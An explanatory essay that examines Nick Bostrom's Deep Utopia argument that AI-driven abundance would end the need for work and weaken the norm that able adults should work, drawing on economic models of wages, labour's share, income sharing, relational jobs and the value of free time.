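# Nick Bostrom's post-scarcity argument and whether abundance would change attitudes to work and effort

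## What Bostrom claims and what the claim assumes

In his post-scarcity argument, Nick Bostrom considers what would happen to work if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) went well. Machines would do the work that people are now paid to do, everyone would share in the wealth, and nobody would need a job to live. People would then be short of time but no longer short of goods, and the expectation that able adults should work, which formed when nearly everyone had to, would weaken. That last claim is about social behaviour, and it does not follow from the claims about technology and economics without a further premise about how norms respond to wealth.

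Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who was the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about how AI might go badly wrong. His argument about work comes from *Deep Utopia* (2024), which supposes instead that people develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely and use it well.

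*Deep Utopia* is an awkward book to extract an argument from. Most of it consists of lectures that an older Bostrom gives over a week, with students interrupting. In a review, Hammerton (2024) noted that Bostrom hedges on several key questions and does not organise the book around a central thesis. Bostrom himself said in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, that the book does not have the structure of a thesis with an argument for it, and that he was not trying to sell utopia. Any numbered version of the argument is therefore a reconstruction from the book, its reviews and Bostrom's interviews.

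### Three conditions and two kinds of redundancy

In a *post-scarcity* condition, material goods are so plentiful that almost no one lacks what they need. In a *post-work* condition, producing goods and services takes almost no human labour. *Post-instrumental* is Bostrom's own term for a condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, paid or unpaid.

Bostrom's argument about jobs requires both post-scarcity and post-work, and either condition could exist without the other. A country could be rich enough to feed and house everyone and still need nurses and electricians to work. Or machines could do nearly all the work while a few owners kept most of the output, which would be post-work without post-scarcity. Writers often treat the two as one condition. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, a review of Bostrom's book, treats a reduced need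 for work as part of the "post-scarcity" scenario.

He also distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. *Shallow redundancy* means only that nobody needs you for paid work. *Deep redundancy* means that there is no practical need for any of your efforts, including the things you now do for yourself. In Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom*, a 2025 podcast interview, he said that if a pill had the same effects as hours on a treadmill, you could still go to the gym, but the effort would seem rather pointless. Decorating your home would seem similarly pointless if an AI system could read your taste and choose better curtains than you would. Studying would also become unnecessary in the scenario that Hammerton describes, because AI-directed brain editing could install the knowledge directly.

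Shallow redundancy is much less strange than deep redundancy. As Chace describes the position in another review, people who had lost only their jobs could still live worthwhile lives by being creative, having fun and doing work they enjoy without pay. Bostrom calls the problem of purpose after work "relatively superficial" and spends most of the book on the deep version.

Whether people would stop expecting one another to hold jobs is a question about shallow redundancy. It arises well before a pill can make people fit, when human beings are still much as they are now. In the deep case, Bostrom also supposes that human nature has become malleable, so that people could edit boredom out of their own minds. Presumably they could also edit out guilt about idleness, which would leave little to ask about how norms adapt to wealth.

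### The argument in steps

Put as a chain, the argument runs:

1. AI becomes able to do virtually all the work that people now do for pay, better and more cheaply than they can.
2. Everyone gets a share of the wealth that results.
3. People no longer need to work in order to live.
4. With goods plentiful, time becomes what people lack.
5. The norms that grew up around work change.

Bostrom assumes that AI can do the work and that everyone shares the wealth. He told Young and Profiting that the book is "more an if then" and does not estimate how likely the good outcome is. He assumes a solution to the alignment problem, the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also assumes a tolerable solution to the governance problem, in which there is no tyranny or big war, rights are protected, and "everybody has a slice of the upside". In the Clearer Thinking interview,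 he said he sets these problems aside so that somebody can get to the question of what comes next. But in an interview with the podcast The Creative Process, he saw a real possibility that machines able to match the full generality of human thinking would arrive within the lifetime of many people now living.

The assumption that wealth would be shared gets less support. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review on an investment blog, says income from capital and land could provide luxury for all "if things go well". It does not explain who would own the capital and land, and critics doubt that the owners would share.

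Chace finds Bostrom's "solved world", in which science has dealt with every significant problem, implausible because each solved problem in the past has revealed several new ones. This seems a fair worry about deep redundancy. It weakens the argument about jobs less, because that argument can hold even if science is never finished, as long as machines can undercut people at nearly everything employers pay for, including work on new problems.

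Bostrom concludes from the two assumptions that people would no longer need to work, and that few could find paid work even if they wanted it. Some people have unlimited appetites, he told Clearer Thinking, and would go on wanting more money, but that would not create jobs for them. If AI systems do everything better and more cheaply, "there would just not be any demand for human labor". He expects something close to full unemployment, with exceptions mainly for work where the customer cares who did it or how.

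"No longer need to work" covers two situations. In one, people have enough to live on and can choose whether to take a job. In the other, which Bostrom mostly describes, people have enough to live on but could not find a paying job if they looked. The difference matters for norms, because it is hard to keep blaming a neighbour for having no job when nobody can get one. Most of the people whom anyone has been able to study stopped needing to work while everyone around them kept working, so it is hard to learn much from them about the second situation.

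The claim that time grows scarce as goods grow plentiful is the step that owes least to Bostrom. It comes from economists who study how people value their time. When Bostrom describes what utopians would lack, he usually names purpose. He worries about people who have every comfort and nothing that needs doing, and he imagines lives lasting thousands of years, in which one more free hour would hardly be precious. The claim about time fits the shallow case better than the deep one, because a person with an ordinary lifespan and no job still has only twenty-four hours in a day.

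Bostrom traces norms about work to necessity. He told The Creative Process that human beings have had to work since the rise of the species, and so "we have kind of defined our identity and dignity around work". In a May 2026 interview with Steven Levy of WIRED, he put the point more harshly, comparing unwanted work to partial slavery and saying that society has invented rationalizations for it. On this account, people praise work because they could not escape it, and the praise made it easier to bear.

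If the account is right, the norm loses one of its reasons once the necessity ends. But people can go on enforcing a rule long after the conditions that produced it have gone, so the argument also needs the premise that values follow conditions. The reviewer Bayesian Investor is more explicit about this than Bostrom, arguing that the values of the people now debating utopia are mostly adaptations to recent conditions, and that the record of cultural change gives no reason to think those values have settled. The reviewer complains that Bostrom spends too much effort on satisfying today's values and too little on the likelihood that they will change.

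Bostrom's remarks to WIRED are also in some tension with what he told Clearer Thinking. There he counted pride in being a breadwinner, or in contributing to society, among the things a solved world could take away, and he treated this as a real loss. If that pride reflects something valuable, then praise of work cannot be entirely rationalization. The two views may be compatible if the comparison with slavery covers only work that people would quit as soon as they could afford to. But then much depends on how much work is of that kind, and what people say about whether they would quit may itself depend on the norm in favor of work.

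### A prediction and a proposal

The prediction that abundance will change attitudes to work is easy to confuse with the proposal to change them. Under that proposal, people can live well without jobs only if their attitudes change, and someone has to bring about the change, mainly through schooling.

Bostrom's public statements mostly support the proposal. In *AI and the meaning of life* (2024), an interview for The Independent, Anthony Cuthbertson reported Bostrom's view that society needs to shift to a culture that "emphasises enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and efficiency", and that this would first mean uprooting the school curriculum. Hammerton reads the book the same way, taking Bostrom's answer to the loss of jobs to be that people need to develop a *leisure culture*, meaning a culture and a schooling that prepare them to thrive without employment. It would "encourage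 rewarding interests and hobbies" and foster the appreciation of art, nature, sport, food and conversation. Bostrom supports the idea with historical examples of groups that have long lived without having to earn a living.

He explained his reasoning about schools at more length to Young and Profiting. He said schools now exist more or less to produce productive workers. Children learn to sit at a desk, take assignments and accept grades, and eventually they earn a living. That makes sense for as long as the jobs need doing. If machines did them, schools could teach children to enjoy life, and give a central place to subjects that are now marginal, such as music and the art of conversation. But on Bostrom's account schools have to keep producing workers until the work runs out, so the first adults to live without jobs would have been educated for employment.

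In these interviews, Bostrom nearly always uses verbs of necessity. Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* quoted him in September 2025 as saying that we would "need to find different bases for our self-worth and dignity". He told The Creative Process that a change in the habits and characters that people celebrate "will require a big transition". This wording suggests that he doesn't expect the old attitudes to fade by themselves.

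He does come close to making the prediction in places. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he compared present moral urgencies to the sun, which hides the stars by day. He suggested that once urgent needs were met, subtler values would come into view, such as honouring a tradition or giving one's life a beautiful shape. But he then said it would be *appropriate* for people to give those values more weight, which is a judgement about what they should do rather than a forecast of what they will do. He also wondered whether discomfort with AI companions is generational, and whether people who grow up with them would regard their elders' worries as hang-ups. That is a guess about how attitudes change, but he did not apply it to work.

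Retirement and childhood may be Bostrom's best examples. Bayesian Investor reports that he offers them as neglected cases of people who do no paid work and whom nobody regards as failures. Someone in 1800 might have found it hard to imagine the leisure that children and pensioners now have. These cases show that a society can stop expecting work from people who once had to do it. However, they fit the proposal at least as well as the prediction, because growing wealth alone did not bring the change. Governments also passed child labour laws, opened schools and set up pensions. Both exemptions are based on age, so able adults of working age are still expected to work.

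The same evidence can affect the two claims differently. If rich people and rich countries held to the work norm as firmly as poor ones, that would count against the prediction. It would not count against the proposal and might even support it, since a culture that does not develop on its own would need deliberate effort to create. The proposal would be weaker if schools could not change such norms, or if people who had learned to use leisure well were no happier without a job than anyone else. Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week, which also rested on rising wealth, did not come true, and that is at least a reason to keep the two claims separate.

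### Norms, attitudes and behaviour

A *social norm* is a group's shared expectation about how its members should act, which they back with approval and disapproval. The *work norm* is the expectation that able adults should work. An *attitude* is what one person privately thinks or feels about something, and *behaviour* is what people do.

A woman of forty-five who inherits enough to live on might still go to an office every day. An observer could infer very little about her attitude to work from this. She may like the job. Or she may privately see nothing wrong with living on an inheritance, but keep working because her neighbours would cool towards her if she said she did nothing. In that case her attitude has loosened, but the norm and her working hours have not changed. Her neighbours might even all be privately relaxed about idleness while each believes the others would disapprove. The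 norm would then survive with hardly anyone privately supporting it, and it might collapse quite suddenly once people learned what the others thought.

The norm could also disappear while hours of work stayed the same. People may stop looking down on those without jobs but keep working because they want the money.

Bostrom's remarks touch all three: dignity and self-worth are largely matters of attitude, the characters people celebrate reflect norms, and how people would fill their days is behaviour. Most evidence covers only one of these. Surveys that ask how important work is in someone's life measure attitudes, while time diaries and employment figures measure behaviour. To measure the norm, researchers have to ask people what they think others expect of them, or watch how they judge somebody who could work and chooses not to. If people who come into money work fewer hours, that is therefore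 only weak evidence that the norm has changed. Similarly, a survey in which most people call work important doesn't show whether they would think less of a neighbour who gave it up.

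## How AI could remove the need to work

Bostrom's claim that people would no longer need to work covers both people who are rich enough to turn down jobs and people who can't find them. These situations have different causes, and AI could bring about one without the other.

### Two routes out of work

Someone who inherits a fortune can refuse a well-paid job because she can live without the pay, even though employers still want her. For a whole society to give up work in this way, ordinary people would need a large income from other sources, such as shares, pensions or state payments. They would also have to prefer free time to the extra money a job would still bring.

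When a translator's clients all switch to cheaper software, the translator loses that work, and the switch does not provide another income. If this happened to everyone, society would be post-work but not necessarily post-scarcity.

Bostrom mostly describes people in the translator's position. In the 2024 Clearer Thinking interview, he gave the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. Growth can never satisfy both of them, but wanting more money would not create jobs for them. Endless human wants therefore don't guarantee that there will always be work for people, contrary to a common argument. Someone will always pay for more goods and services, but the supplier may not be human.

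### The wage ceiling

Suppose an AI system can draft a contract for fifty cents, and a paralegal takes an hour to draft one just as good. If the client doesn't care who wrote it, the AI system is what economists call a *perfect substitute*, and the paralegal cannot earn more than fifty cents for that hour. The machine's cost of doing the same task sets a ceiling on the wage, and the ceiling falls as computing gets cheaper.

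The wage for human labour does not reach zero as long as computing costs something. Bostrom's remark that there would be no demand for human labour is therefore a little too strong, since the paralegal could presumably still find drafting work at forty cents an hour. She could not live on that and would hardly bother if she had a comfortable income from elsewhere, though she might have to take the work if she didn't. "Full unemployment" probably means that no job pays enough to attract a person who has any other income.

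There would still be jobs, so a neighbour without one would be turning work down. This complicates the idea that nobody could blame them because no jobs exist, though people probably wouldn't be very indignant at someone for refusing to work for forty cents an hour.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, start from the same pressure on wages and conclude that society should phase out work as the value of labour declines, beginning with people who produce little and dislike their jobs.

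### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, built the wage ceiling into a model of a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, given enough computing power, or *compute*. He assumes that people acquire this knowledge and that the amount of compute then grows without limit. For each task, people and computers simply add to one another:

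work done = human labour + (compute ÷ α)

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. It may be very high for tasks such as therapy, where patients value a human touch, but Restrepo assumes it is always finite. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would still insist on seeing a person. Much of the disagreement about whether human jobs would survive depends on this assumption.

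Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. He calls work *supplementary* if the economy can grow without more of it, as may be true of hospitality, literature, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

In the long run, computers do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may still specialise in whatever they do least badly, as the theory of comparative advantage suggests, but they would not keep those tasks to themselves. If people alone did some essential task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything that computers did kept growing. That task would then hold back the rest, so it would be worth moving compute into it.

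In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, the economy ends up with this formula:

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replicate all human workers)

A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. A worker earns A times the compute needed to replace them, which is the wage ceiling described earlier. Suppose that replicating the whole workforce would take 100 units of compute and that data centres hold another 100. Labour then receives half of all income. If the data centres grow to 1,900 units, output rises tenfold and labour's share falls to 5%, although wages stay the same. As compute grows without limit, labour's share tends to zero.

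People may keep supplementary jobs permanently, but Restrepo gives no reason to think these would pay well. If waiters cost more than equally good artificial ones, restaurants would switch. People keep these jobs because enough of them do the work so cheaply that automating it isn't worth the computing power.

The figures Bostrom cites for computing power suggest that labour's share could eventually become tiny, though perhaps not soon. By these estimates, a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and all the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹ as of 2023, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The long-run limit might be 10⁵⁴, and eight billion brains would be a negligible fraction of that. However, brains are only a loose guide to how much computation it would take to replace a worker, because an AI system might do someone's job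 with far less than the person's brain performs.

During the transition, wages depend on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to the remaining tasks. If compute is plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate some tasks, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, while those whose skills haven't yet been automated earn large temporary premiums.

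Restrepo also writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Even if employers still paid wages, people would then have one less reason to expect others to work, because they would no longer depend on that work.

### Ten times richer and still poorer

Labour's share is the part of national income that people receive for working. If it is 60% and average income per head is 1, workers receive 0.6 and owners of land, buildings and machines receive 0.4. If AI then raises income per head tenfold while labour's share falls to 5%, workers receive 5% of 10, which is 0.5, and owners receive 9.5. A person who earns the average wage and owns nothing has lost a sixth of their income, even though society is ten times richer. Owners as a group receive nearly 24 times as much as before.

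Small changes in these numbers change the result. If labour's share had fallen only to 6%, wages would be unchanged. At 5%, wages recover once total income has grown twelvefold, and with twentyfold growth workers would receive 1.0, much more than before. A collapse in labour's share therefore makes workers poorer only if the share falls by a larger factor than the economy grows.

Restrepo proves that total wages cannot fall below their pre-AGI level if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He imagines a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce. If they could produce more there than they add to output outside, creating such zones would raise total output. But he assumes competitive markets, which leave no such gains unused. Workers outside must therefore earn at least the old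 wage on average, although those with particular skills can still earn less than before.

The fall from 0.6 to 0.5 therefore requires something else to be scarce. The obvious candidates are land and energy, because workers in the zone would have to bid for them against the data centres. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in that case, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. Fortune (2026) lists grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and water among the current constraints on AI companies. It also reports an International Energy Agency forecast that by 2030 American data centres will use more electricity than the production of aluminium, steel, cement and chemicals combined. Land may be the more lasting problem. The Economist called the label "post-scarcity" slightly misleading for Bostrom's utopia because land would be limited even with superintelligence.

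Restrepo adds that the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce inputs would rise even then, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land would not receive the returns to it.

In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Levy told Bostrom that the United States is already very rich, yet its government denies services to poor people and directs rewards to rich ones. Levy therefore expected that even if AI could provide abundance for everyone, "we would not supply it to everyone". Bostrom replied that this might be right. He said that in *Deep Utopia* he assumes everything goes extremely well, and that if people do a reasonably good job on governance, everybody gets a share.

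This is a fair defence of the book, since a philosopher can ask what a good life would be under ideal conditions without predicting that they will occur. But making it means conceding Levy's point about the real world. In the example, growth alone leaves the person without property worse off and at least as much in need of a job as before. Bostrom's question about what people would do if they didn't need to work would then arise only for property owners.

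On the same figures, sharing would cost little. About 1% of the owners' new income would make up the workers' whole loss. A little over a tenth of it would pay every person the old average income, assuming that the tax did not shrink what the machines produced. So Levy's doubt has to be about willingness to share, since affordability would hardly be an issue. The doubt is still serious, because the United States can already afford more for its poor than it provides, and workers whom nobody needs can no longer use the threat of a strike.

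### Ways of sharing the gains

Restrepo mentions two ways of spreading the income from compute. The more familiar is a universal income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they have a job. Most of the money would have to come from taxing the owners of compute, because wages would be too small a part of the economy to fund it. The government would have to stop owners from moving their profits abroad, and the political system would have to keep the payments going when most recipients contribute nothing the owners need. Trials of basic income can measure how recipients behave, but not whether a country would maintain the payments for generations.

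Restrepo also suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land or natural capital, and distributing the returns widely. A state could own data centres or charge companies for the right to run them. It would then have to claim part of what private firms had built, probably against their resistance, and stop officials from keeping the proceeds.

A government could also spread ownership before the gains arrive, for instance by giving each citizen a portfolio of shares at eighteen and barring them from selling it for some years. This would be cheaper early on, while share prices were still low relative to what the shares would later earn. The portfolio would need to be broad enough to include whichever companies ended up with the profits. People who sold their shares as soon as they could would depend on wages again.

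The choice among these schemes might affect the work norm as well as incomes. Neighbours may judge someone who lives on dividends more kindly than someone who lives on benefits, even if the sums are the same. All three schemes are easiest to picture inside one rich country. A country with few data centres and no large AI companies would have little to tax or distribute, so "everybody gets a share" would require transfers across borders larger than any government now makes.

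### Work that people want a person to do

There may also be more paid work left than Bostrom expects. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas predicts that spending and employment will move into what he calls the *relational sector*, where the person providing a service is part of what the customer pays for. He begins with Starbucks, which had the technology to replace much of its staff and tried to use it. The company decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store and rolling back automation.

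Imas argues from what happened when earlier technologies made goods cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, though Americans eat more than they did. As food became cheap and people grew richer, they spent the extra money on other things. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services very cheap, he expects people to spend more on what rich households already favour. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

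Imas also has experimental evidence that buyers treat AI-made things differently. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but that of an AI-generated one by only 21%, as if buyers felt that an AI system could always make another. It is unclear how far a result about art prints applies to nursing or teaching. Imas thinks it applies widely, and he counts care, education, hospitality and similar services as the core of the sector. These services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

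He accepts that labour's share of income may shrink and argues only that it will remain substantial. He limits this claim to rich countries, and worries about poorer ones that have built their economies on making commodities for the rich.

Philip Trammell, an economist, examined the same possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He first shows that even a mild taste for human services could keep labour's share high. In his illustration, a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services is

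u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. Each further unit of either adds less satisfaction than the one before, and only the supply of machine-made goods can grow. With one unit of each, about 9% of spending goes to human labour. That share rises to about 52% with five units of machine-made goods and almost 99% with ten. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them, while a concert is still worth something.

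Trammell doubts that the world will work like this, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that everyone would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because they would rather have cars and phones. Advanced AI would speed up this kind of invention. Trammell adds that the money could go to land, natural resources and military equipment instead, and that human services take up time that people could give to better artificial ones. He concludes that the taste for human services will probably slow the fall in labour's share but not reverse it.

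In a reply posted under Imas's essay, Trammell objected to using today's rich as a guide to everyone's future. Trammell argued that studying someone in medieval England with forty times the average income there would not show how much of a $40,000 income a modern American spends on human services, because most of what the American buys did not exist then. This seems right about the share of income that labour receives in the long run. It is a weaker objection to Imas's claim that many jobs will remain, since wages can rise while labour's share falls, and Trammell takes no position on whether wages will rise.

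In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier asks how people would get these relational jobs. Imas responds to a similar worry by saying that workers would not need to be great artists, but would need to make a customer feel that someone had made the product for them. That leaves open how many such workers customers would want to pay, and whether those workers could live on the pay without a share of the machines' income.

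### Jobs that change instead of ending

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) defended human work on different grounds in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. He expects AI to transform the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, but over decades. He argued that no single laboratory milestone will put everyone out of work, because most of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Organisations have to fit AI into existing systems, regulators have to change rules, and somebody has to supply the unwritten knowledge that professions rely on.

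Reliability is one such obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an AI agent that scores 70% always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, an employer can hand those tasks over. If it instead fails unpredictably three times in ten at every task, a person has to check all its work.

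He used software engineering to show how a job can survive the automation of its best-known task. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then take responsibility for delivering and maintaining it. AI has shortened the coding, which was only about a third of the work. He expects people in other professions to spend less time making things and more time judging them too, much as sailors went from rowing boats to steering ships. He also noted that employment among radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that the profession would almost disappear within five years.

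Some of what Narayanan said about the limits of AI has already dated. He argued that language models seemed nowhere close to the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. But as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported in his newsletter, an AI system has proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. This weakens Narayanan's case about creativity more than his case about jobs, because a computer could check every step of the proof, but there is no comparable check on whether a hospital has treated a patient well or a company has built the right product.

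Narayanan has a harder time explaining why evaluation should stay human. If AI systems can eventually judge work as well as they produce it, and do so cheaply, the wage ceiling applies to judging too. Part of his answer is political. He thinks it would be dystopian for even well-aligned AI systems to own and run companies, and he wants policy to prevent it. Some jobs would then last because people had decided to keep humans in charge, whatever the machines could do. He also allows that in some distant future people may no longer be able to stay ahead of AI systems working alone, which is roughly where Bostrom's argument begins.

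## Why time could stay scarce when goods are plentiful

The next step in the argument is that people would be short of time even if AI removed the need to work and governments found a way to share the proceeds. Bostrom does not argue for this directly; it is an inference from his premises. Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia*, an article based on an interview with him, comes closest with the line "time is the ultimate resource", but those are the writer's words. The writer means that a life has limited time and that machines could free more of it for things people enjoy.

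Machines can produce more goods but cannot add hours to the day, and most goods take time to enjoy. Bostrom's account of what people would do all day gives this inference some support. He expects them to set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do now. He told Clearer Thinking that using a club is part of a golfer's goal, since otherwise anyone could pick the ball up and place it in each of the eighteen holes. A robot could do that faster, but then nobody would have played golf. He said much the same about traditions, which people cannot honour by building robots to perform the rituals. If people fill their days with activities like these, better machines won't make the activities any shorter, and a round of golf will still take most of an afternoon.

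### The full price of a concert

The American economist Gary Becker worked out how to count hours as a cost in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965). On his account, households combine goods with their own time to produce the things they actually want. Ingredients and an hour at the stove make a dinner, for example. An activity therefore has a full price:

full price = money price + (hours × value of time)

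The value of time is the money a person would give up for one more free hour. For someone who values an hour at $20, a three-hour concert with a $100 ticket has a full price of $100 + (3 × $20) = $160. Time accounts for $60 of that, or 37.5%. If the ticket falls to $1, the full price drops to $61 and time accounts for 98%.

The concertgoer is no busier than before, and the evening has become much cheaper. Time is now most of what they give up to attend, but only because the ticket costs so little. Money used to limit how often they could go, and now time does. With $500 a month to spend, they could afford five concerts at the old price and have plenty of evenings left. At the new price, the same money would buy five hundred tickets, but a month has only about thirty evenings.

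A robot that washed, dried and folded clothes would make laundry cheaper and save people the hours they spend on it. Advanced AI would therefore make time less scarce by giving people more free hours, as well as making goods cheaper. Tickets to some performances might stay expensive, though, if audiences keep paying for human performers.

### The value of an hour without a wage

In Becker's simplest case, the $20 comes from the person's wage. Someone who earns $20 an hour after tax, and can choose how long to work, gives up $20 by taking an hour off. She would work less if an hour of free time were worth more than that to her, and more if it were worth less.

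That yardstick disappears when nobody earns a wage. A very low wage isn't much help either, since a paralegal who turns down forty cents an hour shows only that her time is worth more than that to her. The more general definition is:

value of time = worth of an extra hour ÷ worth of an extra dollar

Here "worth" means added satisfaction. To see how the ratio behaves, suppose that each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount of satisfaction, and that each doubling of their free hours adds that amount too. An extra dollar is then worth 1 ÷ income and an extra hour is worth 1 ÷ free hours, which gives a simple rule:

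value of time = daily income ÷ daily free hours

A worker with $100 a day and five free hours values an hour at $20. If she loses her job but receives $1,000 a day from the machines' output and has fifteen free hours, she values an hour at about $67. That is more than three times as much as before, even though she has three times as many free hours.

Yet an extra hour adds only a third as much to her satisfaction as it used to, and it is worth more in dollars only because an extra dollar now adds a tenth as much. The claim that time becomes scarce could mean that people would want more money for an hour, or that they would feel the lack of hours more keenly. Only the first is true in this example, and it is enough to explain why she would turn down a job, because a job trades hours for dollars. It doesn't show that she is short of time in the way that a poor person is short of food.

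The result also depends on her getting a share of the wealth. If she loses her job and has to live on $10 a day, an hour of her time is worth about 67 cents under the same rule. People who lost their jobs to machines and had no one to support them would have plenty of time but little use for it.

The rule treats goods and hours as separate sources of satisfaction, but goods often make free time better. Someone who owns a boat and can afford to visit friends abroad has more uses for a free week than someone without the money for either. If plentiful goods make each hour more valuable in this way, people could feel shorter of time as they got richer.

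### Whether rich people feel more hurried

The Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) that people were already short of time even as goods became more plentiful. As wages rise, an hour off costs more in lost pay, and people try to get more out of it by using costlier goods or several at once. Linder imagined a man drinking coffee, smoking a cigar, sipping cognac, reading a newspaper, listening to a Brandenburg concerto and entertaining his wife at the same time. Goods also take time to choose, use and maintain, so owning more of them puts more demands on people's time.

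In *Stressed Out on Four Continents*, Hamermesh and Lee (2007) used surveys from Australia, Germany, the United States and South Korea, conducted between 1999 and 2003, to study "time stress", the feeling of not having enough time for everything one has to do. Adults in higher-earning households reported more time stress than adults in lower-earning households who spent the same number of hours on paid work and housework. Holding hours constant matters because many high earners work long days, which alone could make them feel rushed.

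The finding fits Linder's prediction, but either of his two explanations could account for it. High earners own more things, and they also lose more pay when they take an hour off. Only the first would still be true in a society without jobs. According to Createquity's *Stressed Out on Four Continents* (2015), a summary of the study, the sample consisted of couples in which at least one partner worked full time, so it included no households that had stopped working altogether. A better test for Bostrom's case would compare people who have large incomes and no jobs, such as heirs, with poorer people who have as much free time.

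Some high earners may also tell surveys that they never have enough time partly because being busy makes them seem important. Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, cite research suggesting that busyness has become a status symbol because it marks a person as competent, ambitious and in demand.

More recently, the economist Tyler Cowen said that AI had made him much busier because the rewards for hard work are now so high (Cowen, 2026, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind). He argued that an eighteen-year-old who waits until twenty-three to start using AI will be years behind everyone else. Each new model used to excite him very much, but they now arrive so often that he looks at his calendar and wishes the companies would wait a week.

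Cowen expects AI to bring years of intense work, followed by a long "leisure dividend" that, at sixty-four, he doubts he will see unless AI greatly extends his life. If he is right, time could be at its scarcest before people stop needing to work. But in his account people hurry because work brings rewards, which gives little reason to expect that they would still be hurried once machines had taken the jobs.

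### More free hours than people can use

If someone gains nothing from an extra hour, the value of their time is zero, however little they care about an extra dollar. Whether people reach that point is partly an empirical question. Sharif and colleagues looked for such a point in two surveys covering 35,375 Americans, then ran two experiments.

The first survey covered 13,639 people with jobs, in four rounds between 1992 and 2008. They estimated how much time they spent on free-time activities on a working day and rated their satisfaction with life on a four-point scale. Their free time averaged 1.8 hours. Up to two hours, each additional hour was associated with 0.09 points more satisfaction. Beyond two hours, satisfaction fell by 0.005 points an hour, a change too small to distinguish from zero. A worker with two free hours was thus about 0.18 points more satisfied than one with none. For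 comparison, married people scored about 0.29 points higher than unmarried people with similar incomes and backgrounds. Differences in free time accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in satisfaction.

The second survey suits Bostrom's question better because it included people without jobs. In 2012 and 2013, 21,736 Americans described everything they had done over the previous 24 hours and rated their lives from 0 to 10. The researchers asked 500 people online which kinds of activity were discretionary, and counted as free time those that at least 90% said were. These included watching television, seeing friends and playing sport. The average person had about five and a half free hours by this measure.

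Satisfaction again rose with free time and then stopped rising. Cassie Mogilner Holmes, one of the three researchers, said in Well+Good's *Is There a ‘Free-Time Sweet Spot’?* that more free time went with greater happiness for people who had less than two hours a day, with no further gain above five hours.

In the experiments, people imagined having different amounts of free time. Those who imagined too little expected to feel stressed, while those who imagined a lot expected to feel unproductive. In the second experiment, having a lot of free time did less harm when the researchers asked people to imagine spending it productively.

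These results count against the claim that time would be scarce. The average American in the second survey already had slightly more free time than the point at which further hours stopped helping. Someone with no job and fifteen free hours would be far past that point. If the pattern carried over to a society without work, people would have no use for another hour.

This finding might not carry over to a world of abundance, though. In 2012, people with whole days free included many who were ill, and the researchers list income, employment and marital status among the characteristics they adjusted for, but not health. Free time may also be worth more when other people have it too. Someone free on a Tuesday afternoon today will find most of their friends at work.

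The feeling of being unproductive is a harder problem because it may itself come from the work norm. People who grew up expecting to hold a job could find idle hours uncomfortable for that reason alone. The argument would then be partly circular. A shortage of time is supposed to weaken the norm, but people might value their extra hours only once the norm had weakened. The two changes could still reinforce each other, but something would have to start the process. Bostrom's proposed schooling for leisure could do this, since people who had learned to enjoy music or conversation might have more use for a twelfth free hour than others would.

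### Longer lives and other scarce things

The very long lives that Bostrom imagines would make each hour worth far less. At fifteen free hours a day, sixty years of adult life contains about 330,000 free hours, and six thousand years contains about 33 million. If each doubling of lifetime hours adds the same satisfaction, an extra hour in the longer life is worth a hundredth as much as in the shorter one.

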